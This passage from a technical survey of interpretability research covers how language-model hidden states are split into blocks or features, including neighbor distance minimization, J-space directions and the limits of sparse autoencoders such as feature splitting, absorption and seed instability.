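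If one block holds the information, it should account for most of the total effect. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, summarizes this:

G = Σ_r Σ_s |Δ_r − Δ_s| / (2S Σ_s Δ_s)

It is 0 if all S blocks have the same effect. If only one block has an effect, it is (S − 1)/S, or 0.91 for 11 blocks. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

A partition could score well just by having one very large block, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. The last column of the table averages all 15 scores, and the other columns give the unadjusted scores.

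| Blocks | Previous token | Name position, earlier layer | Name position, later layer | Repeated name | Starting year | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coordinates | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the smallest blocks | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
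| Principal components, highest variance in the largest blocks | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Clustered autoencoder latents | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The result is clearest for the previous token. Swapping one block changed the difference between the two names' scores by 3.60, and no other block changed it by more than 0.03. For the starting year, one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points, from a block twice the size.

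Huang and Hahn adapted the clustering method of Engels and colleagues to make blocks from autoencoder latents. These blocks scored higher than NDM's on two tests before adjustment for the number of dimensions, but NDM scored clearly higher on both after it (0.70 against 0.39, and 0.55 against 0.31). This suggests that the latents scored well partly because of large blocks that contain many kinds of information.

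NDM's average is the best of 24 combinations of settings, chosen on the same five tests, so it is probably somewhat too high. The other combinations averaged between 0.52 and 0.71, and the median of all 24 was 0.63. However, 22 of the 24 beat the best result for autoencoder latents, which was also the best of several settings, 13 in that case. Training text mattered more. With OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, instead of a more varied collection, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

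The first two rows compare stored and rotated axes, because the kurtosis measurements could not settle whether the stored axes have an advantage. They had none here, but each block consisted of consecutive coordinates. A coordinate's position is arbitrary, so a consecutive block is much like a random set. If the 64 best coordinates for the starting year were scattered, this test would have split them among many blocks. The result therefore doesn't rule out well-chosen coordinate sets. A stricter comparison would let NDM reorder the stored coordinates but not mix them.

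### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took its value for one token and searched about 1.2 million recorded tokens for others with a similar value in that block. Whatever the results have in common is probably what the block represents. For the word "a" in a passage containing "under a different licence", four blocks after the fifth layer gave four different answers:

- In one block of 96 dimensions, the matches were other occurrences of "a", so it represents the current token.
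- In a block of 64, the matches followed the word "under", so it represents the previous token.
- In a block of 32, the matches were all near position 118 in their texts.
- In another block of 32, the matches came from passages about licences and permission, so it represents the topic.

These four blocks kept their roles when the researchers tried other words. This is the most direct evidence so far that parts of a real hidden state carry different aspects of a text, although the labels depend on how the researchers interpreted examples. They usually required a cosine similarity of 0.85 for a match, but sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches.

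The layer's other seven blocks divide the information less cleanly. Four of them represent the last few words in slightly different ways, as does the current-token block, and these five take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. In one case, a block matched "John" with first names in general, while another matched it only with "John".

Another block encodes different information depending on the input. If the current token is fairly rare and has appeared before, the block groups it with other repeated tokens, regardless of which words they are. Otherwise, the block represents the current token. Huang and Hahn offer two explanations. The model may use the subspace for repetition only when a token repeats, or NDM may have failed to separate two subspaces. If the first explanation is right, a single label would be wrong for this block even if the partition were perfect.

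The researchers could not explain the last two blocks. In one of them, the values for almost all tokens point in nearly the same direction. Their length is about 10 to 50 for ordinary tokens and about 2,000 for the token that marks the end of a text. A similar block four layers later had the largest effect in the test of the repeated name's position. A block can therefore affect the model's behavior even if it is hard to interpret. After the tenth layer, four of 13 blocks had no clear interpretation.

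None of the blocks corresponds to tense or grammatical number. NDM's blocks have at least 32 dimensions, so it could not have isolated these features, given that a probe in BERT needed only 4 to 10 dimensions for part of speech. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy very small subspaces, which the current version of NDM would leave inside larger blocks.

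### Stored knowledge and context in larger models

The method also produced useful blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Researchers have not traced the relevant mechanisms in these models in detail, so Huang and Hahn used prompts that conflict with the model's stored knowledge. A prompt first includes the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from its stored knowledge.

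They then prepared two altered prompts. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the stored knowledge but still allows copying. Replacing only the first mention interferes with copying but leaves the stored knowledge available. Swapping in one block at a time from each altered prompt shows whether copying or stored knowledge depends on that block.

Qwen originally gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn swapped in one block of 256 dimensions from the prompt with two invented names, this rose to 100%. Taking the same block from the other prompt did not change how often the model used its stored knowledge. A block of 64 dimensions showed the opposite pattern and affected only copying. Gemma also had blocks that affected mainly one source, whereas blocks of stored coordinates, random rotations and principal components tended to affect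 both.

These blocks could hold the person's name, or a signal that the name has appeared before, rather than the facts themselves. Huang and Hahn found that the larger Qwen block often held information about the person just named, such as that they were an economist. A third block seemed to hold information about a person recognized earlier in the text.

In Qwen, many blocks of consecutive coordinates were already nearly independent before any rotation, which Huang and Hahn describe as unusual. But blocks of this kind did not separate the two sources of knowledge, so low dependence is evidently not enough to identify the parts that a model uses differently.

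### Dividing by function instead of content

Other methods divide a hidden state according to what the model does with it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* splits it into four perpendicular components, starting with the direction of the model's prediction, followed by directions in which the remainder varies less and less. These components are ordered by closeness to the output, and each could contain many aspects of meaning.

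Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, single out what a model is able to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden state at the same and later tokens, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average across contexts, moving the hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later.

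There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they may span the entire hidden state. But typically only about 25 are active at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as all weighted sums of a small number of directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because adding two of its vectors can give one that needs up to 50 directions. Different hidden states also draw on different sets of directions.

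The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, but it has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's vector into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part in turn for the matching part of another concept's vector, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

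The J-space also holds intermediate steps that the model never writes down. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 questions of this kind, swapping only the J-space part of the intermediate step's representation redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% when the rest of the representation was swapped instead.

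A single aspect of meaning can be represented on both sides of this division. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The model must therefore also represent the passage's language outside the swapped directions, and use that representation to continue the text and detect the inserted sentence.

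Results for tense were similar. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model chose the correct tense, but the direction for "past" was not among the most active. It became active when they used the same passage but asked when the events took place. Information can thus enter the J-space when a task requires it, whereas a method like NDM looks for a block that always holds the same type of information.

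Gurnee and colleagues describe the method's result as an incomplete approximation of what a model can say. It covers only single-token concepts, and averaging over many prompts may miss directions that matter in just a few contexts. Still, the experiment with Spanish and French shows that whether an aspect counts as separately changeable can depend on the task. The swap would count as a complete success if the model only had to name the language of a passage, but as a failure if it had to continue the passage.

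## Sparse autoencoders: how the features change with dictionary size

Neighbor distance minimization divided a hidden state in GPT-2 small into about a dozen blocks. Sparse autoencoders describe the same hidden state with thousands of directions, and the researcher chooses how many (the dictionary size). This choice affects which features appear. If the directions were simply the model's own features, the choice would matter little once the dictionary was large enough.

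### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For a hidden state h, a sparse autoencoder with m latents computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives each latent i an activation f_i that is 0 for most tokens. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimizes

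|h − h′|² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger constant λ reduces activity but allows more error. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions. Some newer designs limit activity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

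The dictionary size m is a separate choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on hidden states from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, changing only m. Five of them show the pattern:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
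| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about nine more are active for a typical token. About 40 directions still describe each token, chosen from a much longer list, so they can be more specific. By changing the dictionary size, an experimenter can vary how specific the features are without changing the hidden states.

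### From neurons to latents

Researchers first hoped to explain networks one MLP neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Two 2023 studies, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*), reported that sparse autoencoder latents were easier to interpret than neurons because each latent tended to respond to one concept. The studies used small transformers and found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

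Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature consists of smaller ones).

The 2023 work had already found feature splitting, in which one latent becomes several as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, one latent responded to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and a third to base64 passages that encode ASCII characters.

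A dictionary can also split a concept that a researcher might expect a single latent to represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary of about 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A probe using both latents detected the letter clearly better than a probe using only one. This kind of splitting does little harm, since anyone who wants the broader concept can combine the two latents.

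### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary contains only finer versions of the latents in a smaller one, or also information that the smaller one lacks. They took single latents from the larger dictionary and added them to the smaller one, a method they call stitching.

Let r be the part of a hidden state that the smaller autoencoder does not reconstruct, and let c be what the new latent adds. The squared error changes from |r|² to |r − c|², a difference of |c|² − 2r · c. If the smaller autoencoder already reconstructs the information in c, r · c is close to 0 and the error rises, because the new latent adds the same information again. If that information was missing, c resembles a piece of r and the error falls.

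Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so latents in the larger dictionary are classified by cosine similarity instead. A latent is "novel" if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. In GPT-2, this threshold predicted fairly well whether adding a latent would help. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the best threshold was 0.4, so the boundary depends on the model and the autoencoders.

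Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's error was 2.70 where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary therefore lacks some features, and coarse categories don't fully explain its error.

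Adding reconstruction latents increases the error, so the researchers used them to replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary. By adding novel latents and then swapping in the rest, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but their effect on the error is less clear. The paper reports in one place that swaps reduced the error on average, and in another that they generally increased it. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced it a lot.

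Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold.

### A dictionary of a dictionary

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. This is the opposite of splitting, because a larger dictionary can merge two aspects that a smaller one kept separate. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes along perpendicular directions, each with size 1. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the hidden state exactly,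 so the loss is lower with the nine combinations, even though color and shape vary independently.

Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in the first one's GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

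To test 1,000 such decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts, called meta-latents, and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance, but the four wrong options were chosen at random, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough to find the right one. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, and replacing their directions with those of the closest ordinary latents made reconstruction only slightly worse.

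These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but they don't show that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The parts also depend on the meta-SAE's dictionary size, which the researchers chose. With more or fewer latents, it might have divided "Einstein" differently.

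### When a specific latent silences a general one

When a general latent and a specific one interact, the general one can also fail to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. For example, a feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent autoencoder on artificial data with this structure. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, and the features had perpendicular directions of length 1.

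The general feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the specific feature in 5%. With one latent for each feature, as a researcher would want, the penalties on these inputs are λ and 2λ, so the average penalty is 0.20λ + 0.05 × 2λ = 0.30λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two feature directions, and the first is inactive whenever the second is active, reconstruction is still perfect, but the average penalty falls to 0.20λ + 0.05 × 1.41λ ≈ 0.27λ.

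The autoencoder learned the solution with the lower training loss. In this solution, the general latent activates only on inputs that contain its feature, but it fails to activate on a fifth of them. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. When the same features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four.

In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent identifies tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 0.81. But it does not activate on the token "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent has about a fifth of the general latent's similarity to the direction that a probe finds for "starts with S", but it activates about five times as strongly, so the two latents add similar amounts along that direction.

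Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. The model evidently used the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S, but the dictionary had assigned "short" to a different latent.

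To measure how common this is, they counted tokens where every latent for a letter was inactive, the probe still identified the letter, and a single other latent that partly pointed along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. In the artificial example, the comparable figure is 0.05/0.25 = 20%. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the general latent is still weakly active or where several latents together absorb the feature.

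Absorption limits how a researcher can use a latent. Someone who turned off the "starts with S" latent to remove that aspect would leave it in place for "short". The latent's most active examples would not show this exception.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A canonical dictionary would also be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

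Sparse autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents between training runs. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M. With nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

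The threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Chance matches are still unlikely, because among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

The overlap between dictionaries fell as they grew, so larger dictionaries were not converging on a single list of features. The overlap also fell when more latents could be active, and it rose with longer training.

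The overlap may be lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found because their dictionaries were mostly smaller and used a sparsity penalty, whereas the main results from Paulo and Belrose used TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on hidden states from layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%.

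| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on how many latents can be active at once. In this comparison, the designs that explained more variance generally had fewer stable latents. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but with TopK that share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

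Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

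The unstable latents of different runs also tended to lie in the same region of the space, possibly because a feature with two or more dimensions has no preferred axes, so each run represents it with different latents. In a test with artificial data, 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

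This would fit the circles for days and months, which autoencoders represent with many latents. But the region in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of 768, or roughly 460, while a plane has only two. We therefore learn little about any particular aspect of meaning from finding the region again in another run.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Features can also come from the method or the text instead of the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described each sampled latent from examples where it was active, and used the description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated it.

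In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

The structure of text is a likely explanation. Suppose a hidden state is h = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features, such as which token is present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying h by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. This changes only the features' directions, so an autoencoder could still find the features. Experiments with small artificial datasets suggested that random MLP layers, which are nonlinear, also preserve or even strengthen this structure.

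In trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues say their result means that good descriptions are not enough to prove that autoencoders learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

Stability between seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones better than automatic description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, they found almost no stable latents, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. Stable latents in a trained model therefore probably reflect something the model learned.

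Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the transformer. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, the encoder or the decoder kept its random weights throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a probe had to detect concepts from a few latents, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The partly random autoencoders did as well as the fully trained ones at changing attributes in RAVEL.

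The first restriction still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. But the fully frozen versions also remained competitive, so high scores on these tests cannot show that a dictionary has found the model's features.

### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

A direct response to the problem of dictionary size is to train several sizes at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n and trains a single dictionary so that the first m₁ latents can reconstruct the hidden state on their own, as can the first m₂, and so on. The early latents have to be general because they must reconstruct every input without the later ones, which can add detail.

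In the "short" example, this removes the incentive for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. Its squared error on "short" is 1 if that latent is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Since "short" makes up 5% of inputs, leaving the latent inactive raises the average error by 0.05 and lowers the average penalty by only 0.03λ. This would reduce the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7, and Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003.

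According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), nested training reduces absorption when features form a hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries tend to be among the best at detecting and removing concepts, but that different training runs may still find different features. The researcher still has to choose a series of dictionary sizes.

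Combining several training runs can make a dictionary less dependent on a single seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Every dictionary in the pool had the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how size affects granularity.

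More training data is another possible remedy. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with far less data, but many individual latents could still differ from the reference's. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Extra data did not consistently reduce absorption.

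### Is there a correct dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. One interpretation is that features are always relative to dictionary size. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find the best sparse description using m directions, and that description changes with m. A single "blue square" feature and separate "blue" and "square" features reconstruct the same hidden state equally well, so the reconstruction error is not evidence that either description is the true one.

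The other possibility is that the model has a definite set of features and autoencoders fail to find it. Korznikov and colleagues showed that this can happen using artificial hidden states with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and nested dictionaries also recovered almost none.

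When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The features had no hierarchy, so this did not test what nested dictionaries are designed for. Still, it shows that a correct dictionary size can exist even when dictionaries match the features poorly.

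More data cannot settle the question either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, but their proof assumes that all of the best dictionaries contain the same features, which is the point in dispute for language models.

Evidence about how the model uses its hidden states could settle some cases. If later layers read "blue" in the same way for every shape, adding a direction learned from blue squares and red circles should also turn a red triangle blue. Color would then be a unit for the model, whatever the dictionary contained. The experiment with "short" comes close to such evidence. The model relied on the "starts with S" direction for that word too, so the gap in the general latent is a mistake rather than a legitimate choice of scale. No comparable experiment has shown whether the model treats base64 as one feature or three.
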